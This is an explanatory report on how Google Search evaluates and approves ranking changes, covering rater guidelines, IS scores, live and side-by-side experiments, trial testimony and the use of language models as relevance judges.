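# How Google Search tests and approves ranking changes, and whether AI model updates could be approved the same way

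## What happens to a proposed ranking change

When a person types a query, Google Search chooses the order in which to list the results, which is called ranking. Google changes Search thousands of times a year. To decide which changes to release, it routinely has paid workers judge the results under written guidelines, tests the new version on a small share of real users, and reviews the evidence. Developers of AI chatbots face a similar decision when they replace one version of a model with another, and they also combine human judgment with usage statistics. Google has done this for longer, and one of its vice presidents has had to explain part of the process under oath.

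### Why an engineer cannot tell by looking

That vice president, Pandu Nayak, testified in October 2023 in the US government's antitrust case against Google. He agreed that a simple word match can turn up as many as ten million pages (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google retrieves tens of thousands of them from its index, the stored catalogue of the web. It then cuts these to a few hundred using signals for how well the page fits the topic, how other pages link to it, where the user is, and what earlier users clicked. Machine-learning systems adjust the scores of the remaining pages, and Google sorts them by score. *Testimony of Eric Schmidt, Executive Chairman, Google Inc* (2011) puts the number of factors at over 200.

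An engineer who adjusts one of those factors can fully understand her own code and still not know what it will do to the results. Scott Huffman, who ran search evaluation at the time, gave a hypothetical example in *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008). An engineer wants to raise every page whose title starts with the letter T by three places, and she brings several queries on which this really does improve the results. The idea is absurd, but anyone who tries enough queries will find a few where a good page with a title starting with T was ranked too low.

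Almost any change makes many searches better and some worse, as Huffman says, so a change has to be judged by its overall effect across all queries. Nobody can look at them all, and about 15 percent of the searches that Google sees each day are new to it. Even for one query, it can be unclear which results are better. Huffman's example is [olympics], which might come from someone who wants the news, the medal count or the history of the games. The engineer therefore needs to test her change on queries she did not pick and have the results judged by people with no stake in her idea.

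### From idea to launch

Suppose an engineer notices that people who search for tax deadlines or train fares often land on last year's page. She writes a rule that moves any page with the current year in its title up three places when someone searches for a fact that changes every year. The rule is a proposed change from the time she builds it until Google releases it to everyone. This example is made up, but it would go through the same steps as a real change.

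Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* summarizes a talk in which a Google ranking engineer described the process. An engineer starts with an idea, then writes code, generates data, runs experiments and analyzes them, repeating these steps until the change is ready. Much of the testing is therefore used to fix a change before anyone has to approve it. Once the change is ready, an analyst writes a launch report, which is reviewed before the change launches.

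In most accounts, the first test of a proposed change is a review by raters. Raters are paid outside workers who judge search results using the rater guidelines, Google's public document of more than 160 pages on what counts as a good result. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes their task. Google draws a sample of perhaps a few hundred real queries, called the query set, and shows raters the results from the current system and from the changed one. Raters judge how well each page serves the person who typed the query, on the Needs Met scale, and how trustworthy and well made the page is, on the Page Quality scale. Google combines the ratings into the IS (Information Satisfaction) score, its main measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 100.

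This is an offline evaluation, a test without real users. Google tells the public that ratings measure the ranking system and do not directly move any page up or down. They may still affect rankings indirectly, because Olivier (2024) writes in *Google leak* that ratings also serve as training data for Google's algorithms.

Ratings could expose an obvious weakness in the current-year rule, which is that a publisher can put a new year in an old title without updating the article. A rater who opens the page may well notice. But ratings cannot show whether the rater guessed correctly what the user wanted, and they depend heavily on which queries are sampled. Huffman recounts a proposal to treat more words as synonyms, which looked good on a plain sample of the affected queries. When his team gave more weight to the queries where users would feel the change most, they found that it went much too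 far and had treated "small" and "big" as synonyms in Chinese.

In a side-by-side experiment, a rater compares two sets of results, one with the change and one without, and says which is better and why. This can reveal faults in the list that rating each page separately would miss. If the current-year rule lifts four near-identical articles above the tax office's own page, each article may earn a decent rating, but a rater who sees the whole list can say what is wrong. However, the rater has no tax return to file, so they won't discover that the deadline on the page they preferred was out of date.

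In a live experiment, Google gives the change to a small random share of users, while a control group keeps the old version. The share usually starts at 0.1 percent, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. Google then compares what people in each group click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click. Sullivan says Google also looks at loading speed, which raters' judgments of a page would miss. In a variant called interleaving, Google mixes the results of both rankings into one list and checks which ranking's results users click.

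Live experiments include unusual queries that a sample of a few hundred leaves out, but they record what people did without showing why. People will probably click a title with the current year whether or not the article is up to date, so the relabeled old page that a rater marks down could look like a success.

The evidence then goes to the launch review, the meeting or sign-off at which experienced staff approve or refuse the change. Google's *Video! The search quality meeting, uncut (annotated)* (2012) introduces footage of a December 2011 meeting about a change to spelling correction. The review met every Thursday at the time. Reviewers can weigh a better rating against a worse click figure, or ask whether the current-year rule should apply to fewer queries. But they take no new measurements, so they can easily miss a harm that none of the tests checked for.

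After approving a change, Google launches it, releasing it to all the users it is meant for. The change can still conflict with others in progress, because two changes that each do well against the current system can do badly together. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* draws on a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024) reports that Gary Illyes of Google's Search team said staff "very often" have to roll experiments back because two of them interact badly.

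The order given here is the usual one, but no source establishes it as a rule for every change. In a Google video quoted in Nozzle's *how google engineers decide what changes to make to the algorithm*, raters come first, followed by live experiments in a "Sandbox" to confirm the result. Schmidt put the "sandbox" first, before "focused testing". *Our Search Liaison on 25 years of keeping up with search* (Kutz, 2022) quotes Danny Sullivan mentioning live experiments before raters. It would be prudent to use raters first, so they can catch a bad change before users see it, and this is probably the common practice. But Huffman says his team wrote a separate experiment plan for each proposal, which suggests more flexibility.

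A single ranking change can go through several tests. Navboost is a ranking system that uses records of which results users clicked for past queries. In 2017 Google cut those records from 18 months of clicks to 13. Under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak went through a document that listed a "random traffic" evaluation, a side-by-side experiment and a live experiment, which he identified as interleaving. He had taken part in the decision to launch, though not in the testing, and he agreed that he would not have signed off without adequate experiments.

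### What the yearly counts can tell

Google publishes how many tests it runs, but its page shows only one year at a time, and older figures are mainly found elsewhere. Schmidt gave the figures for 2010. Schwartz recorded the 2016 figures in *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, when Google published them in 2017, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2019) has the figures for 2018.

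| Year | Search quality tests by raters | Side-by-side experiments | Live experiments | Launches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13,311 | 8,157 | 2,800 | 516 | Schmidt |
| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 9,800 | 1,653 | Schwartz |
| 2018 | 595,429 | 44,155 | 15,096 | 3,234 | Search Engine Roundtable |
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | over 17,000 | about 3,600 | Sullivan |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 148,038 | 13,280 | 4,725 | Olivier |
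| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 | Google |

No later count seems to exist. In July 2026, Google's page still showed the 2023 figures. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says They Launch Thousands Of Updates Every Year* reports that John Mueller of Google used the same figures at an event in New York and said only that he imagined the following year was similar.

From 2010 to 2023, the number of rater tests in the first column grew about 54-fold, side-by-side experiments about 15-fold and live experiments about 6-fold, while launches grew about 9-fold. Google appears to have come to rely much more on raters, although the number of rater tests did not grow steadily. It fell by more than a third from 2018 to 2019 and by about a fifth from 2022 to 2023, even though launches rose both times.

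Dividing launches by tests doesn't give a reliable pass rate, because the result depends on which tests are counted. Sullivan comes close to making this calculation when he compares 17,000 live experiments with 3,600 launches and concludes that only the best improvements make it into Search. Launches fell from 2.1 percent of all tests in 2010 to 0.6 percent in 2023, which would make Google nearly four times as strict, but they rose from 18 percent to 28 percent of live experiments, which would make it more lenient.

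Neither figure is a pass rate, because a single change can go through several tests. The Navboost cut took at least three tests and produced one launch, and an engineer who goes through the loop five times may run five rounds of tests on one change. Other tests may not be for a proposed change at all. Kutz quotes Sullivan on "experiments and ongoing quality tests", and Google says that raters measure the quality of results continuously.

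Google has also renamed its categories. Schmidt's "precision evaluations" checked proposed changes to the algorithm. The later label, "search quality tests", appears to cover routine monitoring as well, so part of the 54-fold growth may come from a wider definition. His "click evaluations" correspond roughly to what Google now calls live traffic experiments. Google's headline totals are also inconsistent. The 2018 figure, 654,680 experiments, is the sum of the three kinds of test. For 2023, the three kinds add up to 861,139, but the headline figure is "over 700,000", which apparently counts only the search quality tests.

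The launch counts have a similar problem. Schmidt described his 516 as changes to Google's algorithm. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2014) notes that by 2012 the total was 665 and included changes to the user interface. (Olivier assigns the 665 to 2018, evidently by mistake.) Google said that its 2018 launches included visible new features and regular updates to keep results relevant. The number of launches that changed the ranking in any year is unknown. Calculating a true pass rate would also require the number of changes that engineers proposed, which none of these counts provides.

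### Who describes the process, and why

Google's public pages give the fullest outline of this process, and Google wrote them to reassure users and website owners. In them, Google promises not to launch a change unless it can be shown to help people. Singhal (2011) made nearly the same promise in *Another look under the hood of search* on August 25, four weeks before Schmidt's statement to the Senate. These pages are good evidence of which tests exist, but weaker evidence that Google never makes an exception, since only Google can see which changes it rejected or approved.

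Schmidt submitted his written testimony to a Senate antitrust subcommittee while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Google. Google wanted its rankings to look like a disinterested service to users. Schmidt called them a "scientific opinion", and precise counts suited that image. There is no particular reason to doubt the numbers, but Google chose which ones to give.

The trial record is stronger, because Nayak spoke under oath and the government's lawyer could confront him with internal documents. But he too had a side, since Google put him on the stand to support its argument that quality explains its success, as The Hindu reported. The government's lawyer pressed him on clicks, presumably because a ranking that depends on user data is hard for a smaller rival to match. Nayak repeatedly answered that Navboost was only one factor among many, which may well be true but also helped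 Google's case. His admissions that didn't help Google, such as that Navboost memorizes 13 months of clicks, deserve more confidence.

Leaked documents and trade reports fill some of the gaps, but they are less certain. Olivier, writing for a search consultancy, warns that much of the leaked material may describe projects that Google abandoned or never took past the experimental stage.

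## Writing the rater guidelines and getting reliable ratings

Before raters can judge the current-year rule, they need to know what a good result is. Google defines this in the rater guidelines, which Nayak called "our product spec", instead of inferring it from clicks. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that live traffic can be "extremely misleading". People click sensational headlines on poor pages, so a ranking that simply followed clicks would promote click bait.

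The guidelines are like a product specification, in that they describe good results and leave engineers to work out how to produce them. John Mueller of Google therefore didn't contradict Nayak when he said in May 2026 that they are "not a guide for search ranking". As Search Engine Roundtable put it, they are a guide to the pages that Google wants to rank. Engineers may use any signal, including a year in a title, and raters check whether the results fit the guidelines.

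Nayak said that Google publishes the guidelines to be transparent and to help website owners. Publishing them probably also helps anyone who wants to fool a rater, by showing what raters look for.

Google revises the guidelines from time to time, often to address a problem it has noticed in Search. In 2017, for instance, it added more detailed examples of low-quality pages. In January 2025, the guidelines grew from 170 pages to 181, mainly because Google added material on spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). The latest edition appears to be the 182-page one from September 11, 2025.

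Each revision of the rater guidelines can change what a rating means. If Google tightens its definition of spam, a page can get a lower rating even though neither the page nor the ranking has changed. To test a proposed change fairly, Google therefore has to have both versions of Search rated under the same edition of the guidelines.

### How a rater judges a page

In a Page Quality task, a rater gets a web address and a form, and judges how well the page achieves its purpose, without considering a search query. According to Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the rater starts by working out why the page exists. A page that exists to help people can earn any rating, so an encyclopedia entry isn't automatically better than a joke. One of Google's examples is a humor site where people post photos with mouths drawn on them, which achieves its purpose even though it looks pointless at first.

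The rater then separates the main content, which directly serves the page's purpose, from extras such as navigation links and from advertisements. Ads don't lower the rating by themselves, because some websites could not exist without them, but distracting ads can. The rater also finds out who runs the site and who wrote the page, and looks for what others say about them. If a site's claims about itself conflict with reputable independent sources, the rater should believe those sources. Google sums up much of this as E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust.

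The rater then chooses a level:

| Page Quality | Typical reasons |
|---|---|
| Lowest | The page is harmful, deceptive, untrustworthy or spam |
| Low | The content shows little effort or originality, the author lacks expertise, or the site has a mildly negative reputation |
| Medium | The page does its job, with nothing that earns a higher or lower rating |
| High | The content is good, and the site has a positive reputation and a high level of E-E-A-T |
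| Highest | The page meets the same tests to a very high degree |

Google sets a stricter standard for topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. Bad information on these topics could harm people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society, which includes elections and trust in public institutions. Google treats the category as a spectrum. Tsunami evacuation routes and advice on when to go to the emergency room clearly belong in it, and a weather forecast may belong. A list of music award winners and advice on how often to wash jeans do not.

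A rater who is unsure whether a topic is YMYL can ask whether a careful person would consult an expert to prevent harm. If most people would be content to ask a friend, the topic is probably not YMYL.

### How a rater judges a result for a query

Needs Met ratings depend on the query, so the rater first works out what the person probably wanted. People may want to know something, do something, reach a particular website or visit a place in person, and a single query can reflect several of these aims. The rater also considers where the person is and whether the query has more than one meaning.

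The five levels are Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets. Google simplified their definitions in November 2023 (Google, 2023). Only some queries can have a Fully Meets result, because that result has to satisfy practically everyone who types the query. For example, a bank's login page can fully meet the needs of people who search for the bank by name, but no single page can do that for Huffman's query [olympics].

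The September 2025 edition added examples for AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for the results page. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), they seem to mirror the examples for two older features, featured snippets (extracts from web pages) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts about a person, place or thing). All three can answer a question before the user clicks anything, so it makes sense to treat them alike.

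But an AI Overview can combine claims from several websites, and one site's good reputation doesn't guarantee that the combination is correct. Raters may have to check more of the answer themselves. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google considers the revision minor and said its overall guidance did not change.

To see how the two scales work together, suppose that someone types [income tax filing deadline] and a rater gets three results. One is a page from the tax office with this year's date at the top. Another, also from the tax office, explains the penalties for filing late but doesn't give the date. The last is an anonymous article with the current year in its title and last year's deadline in its text. Reasonable ratings might be:

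| Result | Needs Met | Page Quality | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official deadline page | Fully Meets | Highest | The responsible authority answers the whole question |
| Official penalties page | Slightly Meets | Highest | The page is trustworthy but answers a different question |
| Relabeled old article | Fails to Meet | Lowest | The title is misleading, and the wrong date could cost the reader a fine |

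A trained rater might rate some of these one step higher or lower. Google needs both scales because a page can be excellent and still be the wrong result, like the penalties page. The article is harder to rate than it looks in the table, because a rater who only skims it might well choose Highly Meets.

### Who the raters are

Google had about 16,000 or more raters around the world in 2023, according to Nayak's testimony. Raters have to read the guidelines and take a test on them. A rater who doesn't know the language or region well enough is supposed to tell their employer.

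Google asks raters to represent the people in their region and to keep their own opinions, religious beliefs and politics out of their ratings. It also tells them to turn off ad blockers so they see pages as most users would. It strongly recommends antivirus software because some of the pages may be dangerous to open.

Raters don't learn how Google uses their work, according to Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, an account by a search writer who took the job. This probably helps testing, because a rater who doesn't know what an engineer hopes to prove can't easily favor the engineer's idea.

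A test on the guidelines can't establish that a rater understands tax law or programming. It also can't reveal a user's intent, which Nayak admitted one "can only hope to guess" (Search Engine Land, *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*).

### Where raters go wrong

Some of the best evidence about rater errors comes from Google's own documents. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, quotes a 2018 document in which Google warned that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge popularity. In another, from 2021, Google warned that raters undervalue fresh results. Oard was an expert witness for the government, and he chose passages that supported his case that user data contains information ratings miss. But Google's staff wrote those passages, and they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their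 own raters.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, gives [c++ iterator decrement past begin] as an example of a technical query. The searcher wants to know what happens when a C++ program steps backward from the first item in a collection. A rater who doesn't program can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and may give the highest rating to the page that repeats the most words from the query. Google could send such queries to programmers, but it would need a way to recognize every specialist query in its sample.

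Freshness is hard to rate because its importance depends on the query. Someone who wants a laptop needs recent reviews, Nayak said, but a ten-year-old turkey recipe may be better than a new one. Sometimes the meaning of a query changes within hours. A Google document that Oard cites gives the example of [nice pictures], which probably means attractive photographs on most days, but on the day of the attack in Nice, France, people mainly wanted news and pictures from the city. A rater who saw the query a month later could easily give low ratings to results that were right that day.

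Clicks can directly show which results are popular, which is hard to judge from a sample. According to an internal presentation quoted by Search Engine Land, click data for queries beginning with "dr" suggested that Google was ranking pages too low if their titles contained "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine). A set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. The raters may have judged those few examples well, but there were too few for anyone to notice the pattern.

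Raters can also misread an ordinary commercial query. The ranking engineer whose talk Bruce Clay summarized gave the example [texas farm fertilizer], which is a brand name. Google showed a map to the manufacturer's headquarters. Someone who wants a bag of fertilizer is unlikely to drive there, but a rater might consider the map highly relevant because it shows the right company.

Other errors come from how Google presents results to raters. Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, testified that the company had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on the mobile version of Search. Nayak recalled an old study in which about 6 percent of queries leaned toward mobile use and 6 percent toward desktop use. Someone who types [bank of america] on a phone probably wants to find a cash machine, while someone at a desk probably wants to log in. A rater who sees only the mobile version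 may therefore prefer a map of cash machines for both searchers.

This choice can affect important conclusions, because raters who follow the guidelines perfectly can still give the wrong answer if they see the wrong page. Google's comparisons generally put it ahead of Microsoft's Bing, but a 2020 document quoted by Oard says the two were comparable on desktop. Another document from that year describes two methods of comparing the search engines that led to different conclusions. In one of them, Bing's results had been collected without the user's location, which made Google look much better.

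Errors that many raters share do the most damage, because Google also trains its ranking on ratings. Google acknowledges in the guidelines that ratings serve as examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and court exhibits give more detail. Oard lists six ranking components that Google tunes with rating data, including Navboost. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records a conversation with an engineer who helped build the ranking. According to these notes, Google fits a curve to data such as clicks and rater labels for most signals.

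Oard calls this "teaching to the test" and argues that it inflated Google's measured lead over Bing, which doesn't train on Google's ratings. The same could happen when Google compares two versions of its own system. If raters trust pages with a year in the title, a system trained on their ratings will learn to rank those pages higher, and raters will then score its results highly. Using separate queries for training and testing would not solve this, because the raters would make the same mistake on both.

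### When disagreement between raters matters

One way to check ratings is to have two people rate the same results. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 results as good or bad. They agree that 50 are good and 20 are bad, so they agree on 70 percent of the results. They disagree on the other 30, and each rater calls 15 of those good.

This sounds better than it is, because some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each rater calls 65 of the 100 results good. If they had labeled results at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545, or 54.5 percent. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

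kappa = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two raters achieved only about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Raters can legitimately disagree, since two sensible people can read a query differently. But people who label search results also judge differently depending on the time of day, how tired they are and what they have just seen. They may also favor whatever is on the left side of the screen, so in a side-by-side experiment Google can vary which version appears there.

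Even considerable disagreement between raters may not change which version of Search scores higher. Suppose a strict rater gives the current version an average of 40 points and the changed version 44, while a generous rater gives them 60 and 64. The raters are 20 points apart on both versions, but both find a 4-point improvement. Random rating errors also tend to cancel out over many queries.

Ellen Voorhees tested whether disagreement between raters affects comparisons of search systems. She did this in the late 1990s at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that runs a yearly evaluation of search systems called TREC. She had three people judge documents for the same search topics. Any two of them agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either one considered relevant. But when she replaced one person's judgments with another's, how the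 search systems ranked against each other barely changed.

This is a good reason to trust imperfect raters when the systems are very different. It is a weaker reason for a typical launch, in which Google compares Search with a slightly altered version of itself, because a few different judgments can reverse the order of two systems with nearly the same score.

The finding also doesn't cover mistakes that favor one side. Suppose the current-year rule puts a different page first on ten queries. Four of these pages are up to date, and six are old pages with a new year in the title. A rater who checks the text will prefer the new ranking on four queries and the old one on six, which counts against the rule. A rater who trusts titles will prefer the new ranking on all ten. If most raters trust titles, hiring more raters will make Google more confident in the wrong answer.

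In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff of NIST recalls an experiment from 2001. He pooled the top results of all the systems in a TREC evaluation and labeled documents in the pool as relevant at random, instead of using people's judgments. The best systems then looked like the worst. Jay Aslam and Robert Savell later explained that a random choice from this pool tends to favor documents that many systems have found. The scores therefore rewarded systems for returning the same documents as the others and gave them little credit for finding good documents that the others had missed.

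Raters can also agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. In early TREC evaluations of web search, several teams concluded that links between pages did not help and probably made results worse. But links are extremely useful in web search, and Google had built its first ranking system around them. More careful raters could not have prevented the error, because it came from the TREC tasks and the definition of a relevant page, which did not match what people actually did on the web.

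### Whether language models could do the rating

A language model can rate a result in seconds, doesn't get tired and may have more knowledge of C++ than most raters. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considers whether models could take over all or part of the work. The authors asked ChatGPT whether it could help with relevance judgments, and the answer was yes, but they point out that this did not show how well its judgments would match people's.

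Later evidence was more encouraging. Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2024 that they had used language models to label Bing results on a large scale, as accurately as human workers did. But just rephrasing the instructions could change the accuracy. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues then compared human and automatic judgments of 77 entries from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The two ranked the entries similarly, and the researchers concluded that a model could replace people for ranking entries.

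Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disputed that conclusion. They cited an entry that was designed to exploit the automatic judge and received an artificially high score. This objection matters a great deal for ranking changes because engineers run many experiments and keep what scores well, so they could exploit the judge's weaknesses without intending to. Human raters have weaknesses too, but 16,000 people are less likely to share all of them than 16,000 copies of one model.

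*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* raises the related problem that the judge limits what the test can recognize. If a search system finds a better answer than the judge can identify, the system loses points for it. A human rater who can't read C++ has the same limitation, but Google can look for a rater who can. A model that judges a more capable system will tend to penalize the improvements Google wants to find.

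A language model used as a judge may also favor rankings produced by other language models. Krisztian Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported preliminary evidence of this in 2025. They also found that models have trouble detecting small differences between systems, and most launch decisions require detecting such differences.

Google uses a language model called DeepRank in its ranking and tunes it on raters' judgments. An internal document quoted by Search Engine Land says DeepRank seems able to learn the common sense "that raters rely on to guesstimate relevance", but not the vast knowledge needed to capture what users prefer. If a similar model rated DeepRank's results, it could easily lack the same knowledge.

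On this evidence, language models are best suited to early experiments, where an engineer wants a quick answer and a mistake does little harm. They could also flag human ratings that look careless, or help raters with technical queries. For a launch decision, Google should still have people rate a fresh sample and compare their ratings with the model's separately for each kind of query, because a model that does well on average could still do badly on medical or very recent queries.

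Google doesn't appear to have said publicly whether language models now supply any of the ratings it uses to approve changes to Search. In 2023, Search Engine Land described the IS score as always a human metric. The September 2025 guidelines are still written for people, and include advice on browsers and antivirus software.

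## Turning ratings into a verdict on a change

To find out whether the current-year rule improves Search, the engineer has to turn raters' separate opinions about pages into a comparison between the old results and the new ones. Google does this mainly with the IS score, and uses side-by-side experiments to catch problems the score can miss.

### How ratings become an IS score

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), Nayak says the IS score mainly measures whether the results are relevant and whether they come from reliable sources. Raters judge the results for each query in the query set. Google combines their judgments into a score for each query, then combines those scores into one for the whole set. Nayak didn't say how much weight relevance and reliability each get.

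The IS score grades the ordered list of results. It is easy to confuse with the IR (information retrieval) score, which Google's software gives to each web page that matches a query and uses to order the pages.

One version of the score, IS4@5, covers only the top five positions on the results page. It counts features such as answer boxes as well as ordinary links. According to Oard, the first position has a weight of 1, and the next four have weights of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20.

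Suppose Google multiplies each result's points by its weight, adds these up and divides by 2.28, the sum of the weights. For the query [income tax filing deadline], Search puts the relabeled old article first and the tax office's page second. If the article is worth 0 points and the tax office's page 100, swapping them raises the query's score by 100 × (1 − 0.50) / 2.28, or about 22 points. If the two pages were in fourth and fifth place instead, swapping them would add only about 2 points, and moving the tax office's page from tenth place to sixth would add nothing.

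Giving the top result the most weight makes sense, since people who find their answer there don't need the rest. But it means that a change that mostly improves the lower half of the page will raise the score little or not at all. Oard points out that better ranking of ordinary links can also have little effect on the score when answer boxes and other features fill the top positions.

### Why most tests need few new ratings

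Nayak explained the method to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia with an example of 15,000 queries. Raters first judge all the results that the current system shows for these queries, and Google stores their ratings. An engineer then runs her change on the same queries. Raters have already judged most of the results she gets, so Google sends only the new results to raters. A change that only reorders the same results needs no new ratings.

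This makes the tests very easy to run. An engineer can run one on her own machine, usually with little or no new work for raters, and needs little or no approval. When the judge asked what the figure of 616,386 on one of Google's charts counted, Nayak said it was individual experiments. Much of the steep growth in rater tests since 2010 may therefore come from engineers trying more ideas against stored ratings, so it doesn't mean that raters do 54 times as much work.

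Stored ratings can go out of date. For example, a rater may have correctly given a high rating last year to an article with that year's tax deadline. If Google reuses that rating, a system that still puts the article first will get credit for a wrong answer, and a rule that replaces the article with a current page may show no gain. Nayak said the ratings are "constantly running", which suggests that Google renews them, but he didn't say how often.

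Reusing ratings also makes it harder to judge both versions under the same edition of the rater guidelines. Suppose a stricter edition lowers page ratings by an average of 5 points, and newly found pages account for 40 percent of the score on the queries a change affects. If the other pages keep their old ratings, the change loses 0.40 × 5 = 2 points on those queries just because raters judged the newly found pages later.

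### How much a point is worth

To give the court a sense of scale, Nayak said removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by about half a point.

The drop looks small because the score is an average over all queries. Many queries have no Wikipedia page among their top results, and when Google removes one, another page takes its place. For example, if the removal affected a tenth of all queries and lowered their scores by an average of 5 points, the overall score would fall by half a point. People who rely on Wikipedia could notice a large loss even though the overall score hardly moved.

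Most proposed changes affect Search much less than removing Wikipedia would. Suppose the current-year rule changes the results for 450 of the 15,000 queries and raises their scores by 2 points on average. The other 14,550 queries stay the same, so the gain for the whole set is:

450 × 2 / 15,000 = 0.06 points

That is about an eighth of what Google would lose without Wikipedia. Before celebrating, the engineer needs to know whether the gain could be luck. The rule won't help every query by exactly 2 points. It may raise one by 20 and lower another by 15. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points. The standard error tells her how much the average would typically vary if she drew a different sample of affected queries:

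standard error = 15 / √450 = 0.71 points

gain in standard errors = 2 / 0.71 = 2.8

If the rule made no difference on average, a gain this large would happen by luck only about once in 400 tests. The engineer has good reason to believe raters prefer the new results, though the true gain on the affected queries could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

She can only detect such a small gain because she tests both versions on the same queries. Some queries are much harder than others. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across queries, and she tested each version on a different set of 15,000 queries, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.29 points, nearly five times the gain she is looking for.

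The number of affected queries also matters. Sullivan described samples of perhaps a few hundred queries, much smaller than Nayak's 15,000. In a sample of 300 drawn from all queries, the current-year rule would affect only about nine, and a 2-point gain would be less than half a standard error. A small sample can still work if the engineer draws it at random from the queries her rule affects, as Huffman's team did. She must then multiply the gain by the share of all queries affected to find the gain for Search as a whole.

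### What an average can hide

An experiment by Fox, Google's expert witness, shows how hard it can be to interpret a small difference. He tested how much Google's quality depends on the amount of user data it has. He had six ranking components retrained on roughly as much data as Bing has, about a twentieth of Google's, and compared the result with a frozen copy of Google's normal system.

The normal system scored 0.113 points higher, with a margin of error of 0.117, according to Oard's slides. Google's lead over Bing was 3.924 points, give or take 0.328. Fox therefore attributed about 3 percent of the lead to user data. His margin of error was about twice the current-year rule's gain, even though his score also came from a large rating program. Retraining six components probably changes results for many more queries than one narrow rule does, and each changed query adds some noise.

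The overall difference in the same experiment was too small to distinguish confidently from zero, but some searches clearly got worse. Oard testified in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the experiment showed substantial and statistically significant differences on long-tail queries, which people rarely type.

The current-year rule could have the same problem. Its average gain of 2 points might come from 300 queries that improved by 8 points and 150 that got worse by 10. If the 150 are mostly about history, where an older page is often better, the engineer can stop applying the rule to history queries. If they are about medicine or taxes, the harm may outweigh the benefit even though the average is positive. She should look at the results for different kinds of queries as well as the average.

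A December 2020 presentation to Google's search staff set goals for the IS score in the coming year, with a separate goal for "next billion users", meaning people in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Without a separate goal, gains in the United States could hide a decline in Nigeria.

When experiments are easy to run, an engineer can try so many versions of a useless rule that one eventually passes by chance. Each version has about a 2 percent chance of showing a gain of more than two standard errors. If she tries 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 37 percent. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard errors would reduce that to about 5 percent. In practice, the versions will resemble each other, which lowers both figures somewhat. The safest approach would be to choose the best version using stored ratings, then test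 it on queries that played no part in the choice.

### What side-by-side experiments add

In the IS score, a page usually gets the same rating whatever else is on the list. This can reward repetition. Suppose someone searches for [olympics], and five nearly identical medal tables each earn 80 points. Using the same weights as before, the list scores 80. A more varied list might look like this:

| Position | Result | Points | Weight |
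|---|---|---|---|
| First | Medal table | 80 | 1.00 |
| Second | Latest news | 70 | 0.50 |
| Third | History of the games | 60 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | Schedule | 70 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | Tickets | 60 | 0.20 |

This list scores only 72, though it would help many more of the people who type the query. Google may correct for repetition, but Nayak didn't mention it. In a side-by-side experiment, raters can notice the repetition. They can also judge the order of the whole page, including results below the fifth, and whether an answer box pushes a better result out of view.

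Microsoft has also used side-by-side experiments. In 2014, its Bing team compared whole results pages on phones and found that Bing was far behind Google. The team partly blamed "sloppy" features that it had designed with mobile "as an afterthought", according to an internal presentation that Google's lawyer read to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Rating each link separately probably wouldn't have revealed this.

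Side-by-side experiments take longer because raters have to judge every comparison from scratch. A stored rating of one page can be useful in many tests, but a preference between two lists is little help in judging a third. Google therefore runs far fewer side-by-side experiments. An engineer who has tried 20 versions of the current-year rule would probably send only the best one or two for side-by-side comparison.

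Suppose raters compare the old and new results for 400 queries, with one rater for each query. They prefer the new results 190 times and the old results 150 times, and call the other 60 a tie. If raters had no real preference, each of the 340 decisions would be like a coin toss. A standard test compares the lead with the amount of luck to expect in that many tosses:

z = (190 − 150) / √(190 + 150) = 40 / 18.4 = 2.2

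A z of 2.2 means the lead is 2.2 times as large as one that chance would typically produce. If raters had no real preference, a lead at least this large for either side would occur about 3 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that raters prefer the new results, but it is weaker than the evidence from the IS score, which was 2.8 standard errors.

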